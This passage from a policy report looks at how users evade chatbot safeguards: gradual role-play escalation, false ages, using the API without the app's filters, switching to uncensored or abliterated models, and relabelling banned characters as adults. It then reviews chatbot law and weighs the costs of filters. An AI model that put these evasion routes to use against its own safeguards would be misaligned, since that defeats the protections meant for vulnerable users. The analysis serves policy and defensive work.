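| Gradual drift in long role-play | Built-in refusals, system prompt, filters that check one message at a time | Age check, log, filters that catch an explicit passage | None; the user may not intend it | Only by checking whole conversations |
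| False age or new account | Self-declared age, suspension, limits per account | Built-in refusals, and any filters that also apply to adults | None for a birth date; more if the service checks documents or cards | Sometimes, from behaviour or reused payment details |
| Programming interface without the app's filters | The app's age check, filters, system prompt and crisis messages | Built-in refusals; the host's own filters, log and suspension | Some, though ready-made chat programs reduce it | The host can; the app's developer can't |
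| Moving to a laxer service | Everything on the first service | Whatever the new service has | None | The first host sees only that a user has left |
| Uncensored copy at home | Everything | Only what the user installs | Moderate and falling; needs a suitable computer | No |

### Staying on the service

Users who try to persuade the model usually give it a reason to comply, such as a profession or a fictional setting, or just insist. A professional pretext raised compliance in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot and got more requests past the guard models in *BabelSafe*.

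A user who keeps trying to get round the safeguards will usually trigger repeated refusals and flags, which a host can count. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) found that a small subset of users accounted for most of the messages that the gaming platform's filter masked. Those were chats between people, and someone who swears a lot isn't necessarily trying to evade a filter. But if chatbot users show a similar pattern, a reviewer could find many of the deliberate attempts by checking a few accounts.

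A romance or horror story can escalate in small steps, which are harder to spot because none of them looks like a forbidden request. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) points out that a company can't control a conversation as easily as it can put a warning on the character's greeting. *LongGuard* showed that guard models also miss more as the text they check gets longer.

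Giving a false age takes no skill, and children often have help. Medianet (2025) reports that most of the social media platforms eSafety asked relied on the date of birth users gave at sign-up. Among children aged 8 to 12 who had used social media, 36% had their own account, and 77% of those had help setting it up, mostly from parents or carers. A stricter check might not stop a parent who is willing to pass it for the child, though parents may well be less willing to do this for an explicit role-play app.

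### Leaving the service

Someone who buys access to the host's API can avoid an app's filters, because the app's developer, rather than the host, often installs them. The host still processes every message, so it can add its own filter or close the user's account.

Switching to a laxer service is easier still. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched directories of AI tools and found 188 web apps that seemed to offer uncensored text. They identified models behind 65 of these apps, 52 of which used at least one open-weight model they classed as uncensored. About 71% of the 52 also offered models with safeguards or closed models such as GPT-4o. On these apps, a user who gets a refusal may only have to pick another model from a menu.

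Some users also evade the rules of laxer services. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play app with over 14,000 active users, prohibits characters involving child sexual abuse and had begun to remove them. Some users kept the theme but described the characters as adults. Muah.AI had also renamed two Dolphin models, so users couldn't easily look up which model they were talking to.

Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the US broadcaster NPR that removing a model's refusals was once a job for a senior data scientist, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. Most people don't need to do this themselves, since they can download a model that someone else has modified. The number of abliterated models (those altered to remove refusals) on Hugging Face grew about tenfold between 2024 and May 2026.

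Running a model locally is still more work than opening a website. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. Even these enthusiasts complained about the steep learning curve, and one called installation "a usability nightmare". Another estimated that an Apple computer would have to run at its limit for six years before it became cheaper than using OpenAI's models. The posts date from March 2023 to January 2025, and installation has probably become easier since.

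### Who takes these routes

Lin and colleagues made one of the largest attempts to count uncensored models. They collected 17,104 models from Hugging Face, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored", and labelled some of them by hand. They used a classifier to label the rest based on their descriptions, parent models and training data. By July 2025, the classifier had identified 11,598 uncensored models, which had been downloaded an average of 15,461 times each.

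That average is a poor measure of how many people want to escape refusals. Only 7.9% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads, and the ten most popular accounted for nearly half of all downloads. The top five were original releases from Mistral AI and EleutherAI. Lin and colleagues counted them as uncensored because they had lacked proper safeguards from the start, and people downloaded them for many reasons. About three-quarters of the 11,598 were compressed copies.

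Hugging Face had flagged 16.5% of the models as "not for all audiences". The low share is unsurprising, because the company mostly waits for users to report a model. The flag is only a warning, and the flagged models were still on the site.

Much of what the cybercrime study found is adult entertainment. Of the 52 web apps, 37 offered explicit role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Lin and colleagues call both kinds of service malicious, but explicit role-play between an adult and a chatbot is legal in many countries.

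Lin and colleagues found 229 applications that used uncensored models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and judged 14 of them (6%) malicious. All 14 were for adult role-play or storytelling, including one that imitated Hitler. 10a Labs later classed 25% of 1,643 such applications as explicitly malicious, so the share depends heavily on the sample and on what counts as malicious.

There is little evidence from criminals themselves. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums, and 32 of them concerned uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other 12 experienced users explained how to build one. These listings show that some would-be offenders use uncensored models, but not how many do or whether the models made them more successful. NPR's examples are similar. In one, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored"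 AI to research explosives for an attack.

Usage data gives a better idea of what ordinary users do. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Role-play made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models processed. Across open and closed models, 15.4% of role-play tokens were classified as adult content. If that share also holds for open-weight models, explicit role-play made up about 8% of their tokens.

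This is probably an underestimate. The classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, which in role-play may be just the description of a character. The data also covered only users who had agreed to share it in return for a discount, and people with embarrassing conversations were presumably less likely to agree. People who run models at home don't appear in the data.

Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that role-players choose open-weight models partly because these models have fewer filters. Price is another likely reason. Many role-players evidently found closed models permissive enough, since those models still handled 42% of role-play traffic in late 2025, down from about 70% in May.

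Over-refusal drives some people away from closed models. Members of r/LocalLLaMA called these models' filters "paternalistic" and wanted to write horror stories or take part in erotic role-play. Some defended erotic role-play as a safer alternative to conventional pornography.

Others had reasons unrelated to content. One used a model in therapy work and needed to keep patients' information private, and another was tired of updates that broke their software without warning. Although these users weren't trying to get round safeguards, they still lost the host's filters and crisis messages. Lee and colleagues don't report how common each motive was. Their sample is also mostly people interested enough to join the forum, so we can learn little from it about those who tried to run a model and gave up.

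### Does easy substitution make safeguards pointless?

Anyone determined enough can download an unfiltered model for free, so a filter seems to inconvenience honest users without stopping dangerous ones. Members of r/LocalLLaMA made a similar argument against regulation, saying that bad actors will always exist, whatever models are available. They also expected that removing models from trusted hubs would push people towards less secure sources.

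In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, Ambrose (2026) objects only to particular measures. She calls age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans ineffective approaches borrowed from social media, but she supports parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

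The substitution argument, that safeguards are pointless because blocked users will go elsewhere, is largely right for a capable adult who wants one specific forbidden thing, but it doesn't hold for every user. If a filter blocks 100 people and 30 of them go elsewhere, the filter was pointless only if those 30 include nearly everyone who would have caused or suffered harm. That is plausible for attack planning, where people usually form the intention before they use the chatbot, but much less plausible for self-harm, because the conversation itself can make a vulnerable person worse.

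When a site removes models, some users may look elsewhere, and there is some evidence of this for image models. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, removed those made to imitate real people. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that the sharing of tools for making fake sexual images rose briefly on the anonymous forum 4chan about two months later, which suggests that some users had moved there. But few of the requests for images on 4chan were fulfilled, so many people who wanted them may have gone without. Switching is probably easier for chatbot users, because someone who has downloaded an uncensored text model can use it without a stranger's help.

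**Casual users.** Users of companion apps become attached to a particular character, which gives them an extra reason not to leave. According to *Me and My Bot* (2026), many users experienced a genuine loss when the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, and the company reversed its decision. This suggests that users don't always see another chatbot as a substitute. It also shows that an unpopular restriction can fail even if no one evades it.

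Sexual role-play may matter to fewer users than the Replika dispute suggests. It made up less than 8% of the posts about relationships with chatbots that *Me and My Bot* examined on Reddit, while companionship and romance were each about six times as common. The true share may be higher, because some of the forums ban explicit material and people may be reluctant to discuss sex in public. In Chai's 2023 experiment, users returned at least as often after the company added a filter, which also suggests that a moderate safeguard needn't drive most people away.

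Operators should still care about users who leave. A novelist who switches to a model on their own computer because a chatbot refused to write a murder scene also loses the chatbot's crisis messages. A service that allows the scene and keeps those messages may protect the novelist better than a stricter one.

**Minors.** Most children who use AI encounter the default settings of a mainstream assistant. In a survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 in early 2026, eSafety's *Talking to machines* found that 78% had used an AI assistant and 8% an AI companion. The Educator's *AI assistants now used by 4 in 5 Australian children* reports that 70% had used ChatGPT. Changing ChatGPT's defaults would therefore affect far more children than changing those of any permissive chatbot. But the figures don't show how many of the 8% turned to a companion because an assistant had refused them something.

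Australia's minimum age for social media should provide better evidence on whether a restriction that some children get round still reduces use. eSafety's *Early days early insights* (2026) covers only the first three months, but later surveys will track how many children have accounts. The results may not carry over to chatbots, which children can use even if their friends don't.

Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counter-terrorism research centre, told NPR that the more worrying part is how modified models encourage users, especially people with no other social connection. An isolated person in crisis may never have looked for an uncensored model. The Belgian man who died in 2023 was using an ordinary companion app, and one of the Nomi characters that encouraged suicide was on default settings. Safeguards on those services could have made a difference even though laxer chatbots existed.

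Barriers on bridges prevent suicides even though other methods remain available, which is some reason to expect that small obstacles in a chatbot could help too. The analogy is loose because a crisis message, unlike a barrier, doesn't physically stop anyone. Vice still obtained suicide methods despite Chai's message. None of these studies followed people after a refusal or a crisis message to see whether they sought help, rephrased the request or went to another chatbot. A host that keeps logs could at least measure how many users rephrased the request or stopped using the service.

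## What does the law require of those who modify, host or offer these chatbots?

Most legal duties fall on whoever offers a chatbot to the public. Someone who modifies a model has far fewer duties, and someone who only uploads the files has few beyond obeying the criminal law.

### Modifying or hosting a model

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually its maker. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must document the model for regulators and for firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them for dangers, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

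Fine-tuning someone else's model rarely makes the modifier a provider. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one-third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

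A firm that fine-tunes a model with 24 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of role-play would use about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, by a common rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Even the lower substitute threshold is about 2,300 times higher, so the firm would need some 230 billion tokens to reach it.

The threshold measures the computing power used to modify a model, not the danger of the result. Abliteration uses so little that someone can remove nearly all of a model's refusals without coming close to the threshold. That person could arguably still count as a provider. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the underlying test, applied case by case, is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic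 risk. Removing the refusals of a very capable model could plausibly raise its systemic risk. But the FAQ describes the threshold as the specific condition for becoming a provider, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

For most models, a modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data. Many derivatives have no model card, so this documentation would be an improvement, but it wouldn't restore any refusals that the modifier removed.

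Makers of open-weight models get a partial exemption. If the licence is truly free and open-source and they don't charge for the model, they don't have to write the documentation or appoint a representative in the EU. They must still have the copyright policy and the training summary, and models with systemic risk get no exemption.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Makers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so if a chatbot is built on an older model, that model's paperwork may not be due yet.

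A host that serves somebody else's model usually isn't its provider either. The FAQ defines placing a model on the market as first making it available in the EU, whether as a download or through an API, and a host that lists a model already available there doesn't do that.

### Offering a chatbot in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes those used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. The law clearly covers a role-play app but not a dedicated security tool. A general assistant with a permissive policy is harder to classify, because some people will confide in it.

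To let anyone use the chatbot, the operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express thoughts of either, and the operator must publish the protocol's details. The operator must also say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

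Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. This gives small operators a reason to comply even if no regulator notices them.

The law requires a protocol but sets no minimum for how many crises it must detect. A simple list of terms like Character.AI's might satisfy this requirement. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, which won't show how many they should have made. But they must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation, and a plaintiff could argue that a list of terms doesn't qualify.

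The governor signed a second law, *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026), on 10 September 2026. It requires an operator either to determine each user's age by methods set out in state law or to give every user the protections meant for children. Those protections include measures against obscene material and simulated romance, so a service for adult role-play has to check ages.

Operators that exclude children are exempt from most of the law's other duties, including risk assessments and audits. Starting in July 2027, they must publish a description of their age checks. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. If an operator negligently skipped the check and 100 children got in as a result, the penalty could reach $500,000.

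SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's protections for users the operator knows to be minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. The deletion has no specified start date, so it presumably takes effect on 1 January 2027, like most Californian laws signed this year. Most of the new protections start on 1 July 2027. Read literally, SB 1119 therefore leaves six months in which neither the old protections nor most of the new ones apply, though the self-harm protocol stays in force throughout.

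### Offering a chatbot in New York

New York already has a similar law on AI companions. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) also requires notifying users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation (at most once a day) and at least every three hours after that. The state's attorney general enforces both rules, according to Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

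A much broader law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, so it reaches general assistants as well as companions. It exempts research and technical tools only if they can't respond on other subjects, so a security chatbot that also writes poems would be covered.

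The law bars operators from offering minors 12 kinds of feature, including sexually explicit output, flattery, claims to have human emotions, and the use of personal information that the user shared more than 12 hours earlier. Together, these features make up most of what a companion app sells. An operator may offer them only to users it has established are adults, so an operator that doesn't check users' ages can't lawfully offer them to anyone.

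Operators can accept a user's word about their age only if the user claims to be a minor. They must offer at least two ways to check age, one of which avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must delete the age data immediately after the check.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and a contract can't shift that liability to someone else in exchange for access. A host whose customers are all developers can argue that the developers are the operators, but a host that also sells chat access to private individuals is probably an operator itself.

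### Offering a chatbot in Australia

Australia has an industry standard for unlawful material, such as child sexual abuse and pro-terror content, and industry codes for material that adults may see but children may not. eSafety's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025) lists the codes' main targets as pornography, high-impact violence, and material that encourages self-harm, suicide or disordered eating. The codes also cover text-based companion chatbots.

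The overview defines online pornography as sexually explicit images or video, but it would be risky for operators of text-only erotic chatbots to rely on that definition to avoid the strictest measures. MLex's *Australia introduces age checks for AI-companion chatbots, porn sites* (2026) reports that users have had to prove their age to use companion chatbots since 9 March 2026, and it mentions no exception for text.

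eSafety's *Codes and Standards* (2025) sorts services by risk. A service whose AI can produce material rated R18+ or X18+, the Australian ratings for adults, would probably count as "high impact generative AI". Under the age-restriction code, its operator must assess the risk or accept the highest risk rating without an assessment. Companies that only develop the underlying models get the lowest rating under the standard.

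A company that breaches the standard can face a court penalty directly. If it breaches a code, eSafety must first issue a written direction, and the company faces a penalty if it ignores that direction. The maximum penalty for a company is 150,000 penalty units of A$330 each, or A$49.5 million.

The newly passed Digital Duty of Care Bill goes further. *Australia’s online safety chief rejects censorship fears over new bill* (Stan, 2026), published two weeks before the final vote, reported that the bill would require companies to look for and prevent harm before it happens and to check ages where children might see pornography, with fines of up to A$109 million. *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* (Telecompaper) reported that the lower house had also extended the bill's definition of harm to chatbots that simulate intimacy and encourage children to depend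 on them. Operators should check the final wording and when each duty starts.

Google, Meta, TikTok and Snap warned that companies would remove too much content for fear of liability. Commissioner Inman Grant replied that she had seen no sign of this, and that most excessive removals came from automated moderation without human checks. That is less reassuring for a small operator that permits dark fiction, because it may only be able to afford automated moderation.

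### Britain and the EU

Britain's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot service if users can share characters or chats with each other, or if it works as a search engine, according to a November 2024 open letter from Ofcom, the regulator. A service that publishes pornography must also use highly effective age checks, unless the pornography consists only of text. A private erotic chatbot could therefore fall largely outside the Act if it produces only text, but not if it also generates images. In February 2026 the government promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots, so an operator should check whether that has happened before opening to British users.

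In the EU, article 50 of the AI Act requires chatbot providers to make clear that users are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark generated content, including text, in a form that software can detect.

### Prohibitions that apply to everyone

No content policy can permit sexual material involving children, but countries define it differently. Australia's ban extends to text, while the US federal definition of child pornography covers only visual material. US prosecutors have, however, used obscenity law against written stories. An operator that serves several countries should follow the broadest definition, because the narrower ones do not protect a text-only service from liability.

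Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned "nudification" apps, which create fake nude pictures of real people. The same ban covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Nudification becomes a practical concern for a text chatbot's operator once users can generate images or upload photos.

| Rule | Whom it mainly binds | Status in December 2026 |
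|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model duties | Makers; very few modifiers | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, chatbot disclosure | Operators | In force since August 2026 |
| EU nudification ban | Those who offer or use such tools | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | In force; yearly reports from July 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | Operators of companion chatbots | Signed; age checks apparently from January 2027, most other duties from July |
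| New York companion law | Operators of companion chatbots | In force since November 2025 |
| New York S. 9051-B | Operators of most chatbots | Signed; starts 1 January 2027 |
| Australian age-restriction codes | Operators, app stores, model hubs and others | In force for chatbots since March 2026 |
| Australian Digital Duty of Care | Online services | Passed; operators should check start dates |
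| UK Online Safety Act | Some chatbot operators | In force |

### One firm in three cities

Suppose a firm with five employees and €2 million in annual turnover fine-tunes a Chinese open-weight model for adult role-play. It rents servers, offers text only, bans minors, and launches in December 2026 to users in Sydney, Paris and Los Angeles.

**In Sydney**, the firm must:

- assess the risk of children reaching restricted material, or accept the highest risk rating
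- check that users are adults
- keep child sexual abuse and pro-terror material off the service, including in text
- answer if eSafety sends it a transparency notice like those it sent to four companion services in 2025.

**In Paris**, the firm must:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI, and mark the output as artificial
- keep minors away from pornographic text. Article 227-24 of the French penal code covers pornographic messages in any medium, and a minor's claim to be 18 is no defence
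- have a lawful basis, such as explicit consent, for storing conversations about users' sex lives, which EU privacy law treats as sensitive data.

The firm could be fined up to €60,000 (3% of its turnover) for breaking the disclosure rule, because the AI Act applies the lower of its two caps to small companies.

The firm's fine-tuning falls far below the threshold, so the Chinese maker normally keeps the duties for the model itself. However, the maker is exempt from those duties if it has explicitly excluded the EU market, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The duties would then probably fall to the firm. Tencent published several of its Hunyuan models under a licence that excluded the EU, so the firm should read a model's licence before it starts training.

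**In Los Angeles**, the firm must:

- maintain and publish a self-harm protocol with crisis referrals
- say that its characters are artificial if users could be misled, and warn that the service may not suit some minors
- determine users' ages, apparently from 1 January 2027
- publish a description of its age checks and report its crisis referrals, from July 2027.

Unless the firm blocks users in New York, they can use the service too, and from January they must pass one of at least two kinds of age check.

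Asking users to tick a box confirming their age would not meet the legal standard in Paris or New York, and would be hard to defend in Sydney. California is more lenient, since its first method relies on an age bracket supplied by the user's device or app store. The firm could run a different check in each place, but with only five employees it may well find it simpler to use the New York check everywhere and confirm that it meets the other standards.

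### People who only upload files

If the firm never opens its app and only uploads the fine-tuned model to a hub, nearly all the duties above no longer apply. The firm isn't a provider under the EU threshold, and a set of weights without an interface hardly counts as a companion chatbot under Californian or New York law. Anyone else who builds an app on the files becomes the operator.

Australia instead puts the responsibility on the hub, which it classes as a "model distribution platform". How much the hub must do under the age-restriction code is unclear, because eSafety's guidance lists such platforms both among services that must assess their risk and among those without a risk rating.

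Criminal law still applies to the uploader. Training data can be illegal to possess, and giving a tool away doesn't exempt it from the AI Act's bans. An uploader could argue that the bans cover only finished systems and that weights alone are a model. That argument would be weaker for files packaged as a ready-to-use nudification tool.

### What licence terms can do

A licence is the only legal tool a maker can attach to the files themselves. *Beyond the Binary* notes that standard open-source licences such as MIT and Apache mainly govern copyright and redistribution, not what people do with the product. If the Chinese model came under one of these, the licence would require little more of the firm than keeping the notice with any copies.

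Other licences forbid particular uses and require anyone who passes the model on to include the same terms. But a contract normally binds only people who agreed to it, so if a modifier drops the terms, someone who downloads the derivative may never have accepted them. Copyright could still bind that person, but courts have yet to settle whether it protects weights, which are calculated by a program rather than written by a person.

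Enforcement also depends on the maker learning of a breach. A maker can't see what someone does with a model at home, but a company that sells a chatbot can be identified and has customers and money to lose. The maker can end the company's licence, sue it, or ask a hub to remove its files. Licence terms can therefore deter a business from offering a forbidden service, but they do very little to limit private use.

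The AI Act exempts makers from writing certain documentation only if their licence freely allows use, modification and distribution, so a maker who adds a long list of forbidden uses may have to write that documentation.

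## How should a developer decide which safeguards to keep, remove or add?

The law sets a minimum, but a developer still has to decide what else a permissive chatbot should refuse. It is best to decide this separately for each type of content. A developer who chooses only between "strict" and "uncensored" may loosen the rules on suicide methods when they meant only to loosen those on murder scenes.

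### A procedure

1. List the safeguards that the model and the host already provide.
2. Divide content into categories that may need different rules.
3. For each category, estimate who asks, how bad a wrong answer would be, what a wrong refusal would cost, and how much the chatbot adds to what people can already get.
4. Choose where to act: in the model, the system prompt, a filter, the user's account or the screen around the reply.
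5. Test the finished product again.
6. Record the decision and the reasons for it.

The list of existing safeguards should be specific to the exact model, because even two sizes of one model can differ. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, in a set of difficult test conversations, 3.3% of the larger model's replies on sexual content involving minors were unsafe, compared with 13.4% of the smaller model's. For self-harm instructions, the rates were 9.0% and 10.1%. A developer who picks the smaller model to save money therefore gives up a lot of protection against sexual content involving minors, but very little against self-harm instructions.

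The developer should also ask the host for its system prompt. OpenAI trained both models to put the host's instructions above the developer's, and the developer's above the user's. OpenAI didn't train the models' raw reasoning to follow its content rules, so it warned developers to filter the reasoning before showing it to users.

A category should be narrow enough for one rule to suit everything in it. "Sexual content" is too broad because scenes about adult characters, children and real people need different rules. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* gives an example of separating categories in a model for security work. Microsoft trained the model to forget content that could help with weapons, violence, self-harm or endangering children, while some other security models have few guardrails of any kind.

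When a developer estimates who asks, it helps to separate deliberate misuse from reckless use by careless or misinformed people, as *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) recommends. A warning may be enough for a careless user, but it won't stop someone intent on misuse.

Tse and colleagues ask similar questions about whole models: where people will use a model, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could cope. They point out that a model's risk can change with its users even if its abilities don't. They don't ask about the harm a wrong refusal does, presumably because they are deciding whether to release a model and weigh the benefits of openness separately. A chatbot developer has to consider that harm, because avoiding wrong refusals is the main reason to have a permissive policy.

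The estimates fit into a simple comparison. Suppose that answering a share *p* of the requests in a category would be harmful. A filter catches a share *d* of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks a share *f* of the others. *H* is the average harm from one bad answer, *C* is the cost of one wrong refusal, and *m* is the share of the harm that would not have happened without this chatbot. The filter does more good than harm if

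*p* × *d* × *m* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*

Nobody knows *H* or *m* precisely, but the two sides often differ by a factor of a hundred or more, in which case rough guesses are good enough. If the two sides are close, the developer should look for a better filter or a different kind of safeguard. The comparison doesn't apply to content that the law forbids outright.

Where to act depends on the kind of problem.

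| Problem | Where to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses something the policy allows | System prompt, then a different model or more training | A filter can only block more |
| The rule concerns tone or degree | System prompt | Easy to change, and an occasional lapse does little harm |
| Bad replies are rare but severe | Output filter and human review | Works even if the model ignores its instructions |
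| A reply suits some users but not others | Age check or account setting | A text filter can't tell who is reading |
| The user may be in danger | Crisis message or supportive reply | A refusal could leave the user without help |

The record should include the model version, the estimates, the date and anything that would reopen the decision, such as evidence that children use the service. OpenAI set a good example with gpt-oss. Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about how it tested the model for misuse. OpenAI acted on 11 and published its reasons for not adopting three that the reviewers had marked as urgent.

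### An adult fiction service

Suppose a service for adult fiction handles 100,000 messages a day. Of these, 30,000 ask for explicit scenes between adult characters, 500 mention suicide or self-harm, and 200 concern weapons. The developer counts one wrongly refused message as one point of harm and scores everything else relative to that. These numbers are invented, and a real developer would use its own.

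If every user is an adult, the developer should allow explicit scenes. Blocking them would lose 30,000 points a day and prevent very little harm, because the readers asked for them. If the model refuses to write them, the developer needs a different system prompt or model. The guard model should still block sexual content involving children.

**Self-harm.** Suppose 450 of the 500 messages are about fictional characters and 50 are from users talking about themselves. The software can't reliably tell them apart. Blocking all 500 would lose 450 points and cut off the 50 people who most need a good reply.

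Showing a helpline number beside the reply does much less harm than refusing. If it annoys a novelist a tenth as much as a refusal does, the total harm is 45 points a day. It is worth doing if it helps the other 50 people by an average of more than 0.9 points each.

The service also needs an output filter for dangerous replies. Suppose ten of the 500 replies encourage suicide or describe methods. The filter catches six of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 490, or about 25. Replacing the flagged replies with supportive ones is worthwhile if a dangerous reply is more than about four times as bad as an interrupted scene, as almost everyone would surely agree it is.

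**Weapons.** The answer depends more on the estimates here. Suppose 198 of the 200 messages ask for ordinary scenes and two seek working instructions. A filter that catches 70% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 20% of the scenes would stop 1.4 harmful requests and block about 40 scenes a day. Suppose also that 95% of the harm would happen anyway, because people could find the instructions elsewhere. The filter is then justified if the harm that follows an answered harmful request is, on average, more than about 570 times as bad as refusing a scene.

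That average includes many people who would never use the instructions. If one in 10,000 used them to kill someone, the filter would be justified as long as a death is worse than about 5.7 million refused scenes. At ten cents a scene, that is $570,000, far less than the value US government agencies place on preventing a death. So the developer should block working instructions for bombs and other weapons that could kill many people. The filter would do more harm than good for questions about how a medieval sword was sharpened, because the potential harm is so much smaller.

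The result depends heavily on the assumption about substitutes. If 50% of the harm would not have happened without the chatbot, rather than 5%, the threshold falls from 570 to 57.

**If a tenth of the users are minors**, the decision about explicit scenes changes. Assuming minors ask for the same things as adults, they make 3,000 of the 30,000 explicit requests. Let *M* be the harm, in points, of showing a minor one explicit scene. Suppose an age check would keep out 90% of minors but also drive away 10% of adults, and that the adults driven away send a total of 9,000 messages a day.

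| Option | Cost in points per day | Cheapest if |
|---|---|---|
| Allow explicit scenes for everyone | 3,000 × *M* | *M* is below about 3 |
| Require an age check | 9,000 + 300 × *M* | *M* is between about 3 and 60 |
| Block explicit scenes for everyone | 27,000 | *M* is above 60 |

Few people would think that showing a child an explicit scene is less than three times as bad as refusing one to an adult, and in many places the law rules out allowing explicit scenes without an age check anyway. The developer then has to choose between an age check and a ban. A check that kept out 98% of minors without driving away more adults would make that choice easier, because it would be the best option until *M* reached 300.

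The other two decisions stay the same. A dangerous reply about suicide may be even worse for a 14-year-old, but the service already shows everyone the helpline number and filters every reply. The weapons filter doesn't depend on age either. A developer that wrongly assumed all its users were adults would therefore get one of the three decisions badly wrong.

### Two versions of DeepSeek R1

In early 2025, two American companies modified DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model that evaded politically sensitive questions or answered them with the Chinese government's view. Both companies wanted to remove this censorship, but they treated harmful requests very differently.

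R1 already complied with many harmful requests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the maker's own paper, reports a HarmBench score of 89.3 out of 100, with 35.0 in brackets, apparently for the model without DeepSeek's external risk controls. The paper recommends that developers add similar controls. DeepSeek attributed the weak result to questions about intellectual property, but *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent evaluation, found a wider problem. R1 gave harmful answers to 58.8% of requests for misinformation and to many requests about cybercrime and about chemical and biological weapons. Gemma 2, a small Google model, complied with only 3.6% of the requests about chemical and biological weapons and refused all the other requests.

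Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, called its version of DeepSeek R1 "R1 1776". It identified about 300 censored topics and used a classifier to help collect 40,000 prompts in several languages, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes tests that used over 1,000 prompts to check whether the model still evaded sensitive subjects, and tests of its mathematics and reasoning. The card reports no test of how the model responds to harmful requests. Perplexity may have run one, but a developer can't rely on unpublished results.

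Microsoft released its version, MAI-DS-R1, in April 2025. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report in *Introducing MAI-DS-R1* that they trained it on roughly 350,000 examples about blocked topics and 110,000 safety examples, which included harmful requests for it to refuse. They then compared all three models.

Of 3,300 prompts about blocked topics, Microsoft's model answered 99.3%, Perplexity's 99.1%, and the original R1 roughly 45%. On 320 HarmBench requests, Microsoft's model produced harmful content less than half as often as either Perplexity's model or the original R1. The testers checked both the final answers and the visible reasoning.

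So removing political censorship doesn't require a developer to accept more harmful answers. But Microsoft was testing its own product against a competitor's, and HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text. In one published example, only Microsoft's model refused to give the lyrics of a Billy Joel song. Some of the improvement may therefore concern copyright, which matters little to a developer worried about weapons. Hassan and colleagues report that their model did better in nearly every category, but a developer should check the results in the categories that matter to its product.

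In another example, the testers asked how to steal cars. Microsoft's model began with a refusal but then named mostly the same vulnerable cars as the original R1, and their weaknesses. The reply was shorter and less detailed than R1's, but it resembles the hedged compliance in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot.

Perplexity reported that its version matched the original in mathematics and reasoning, but Microsoft's model card, *MAI-DS-R1*, notes that this version did significantly worse on a set of maths problems in Chinese. A developer who changes how a model handles Chinese politics should probably test its other abilities in Chinese too.

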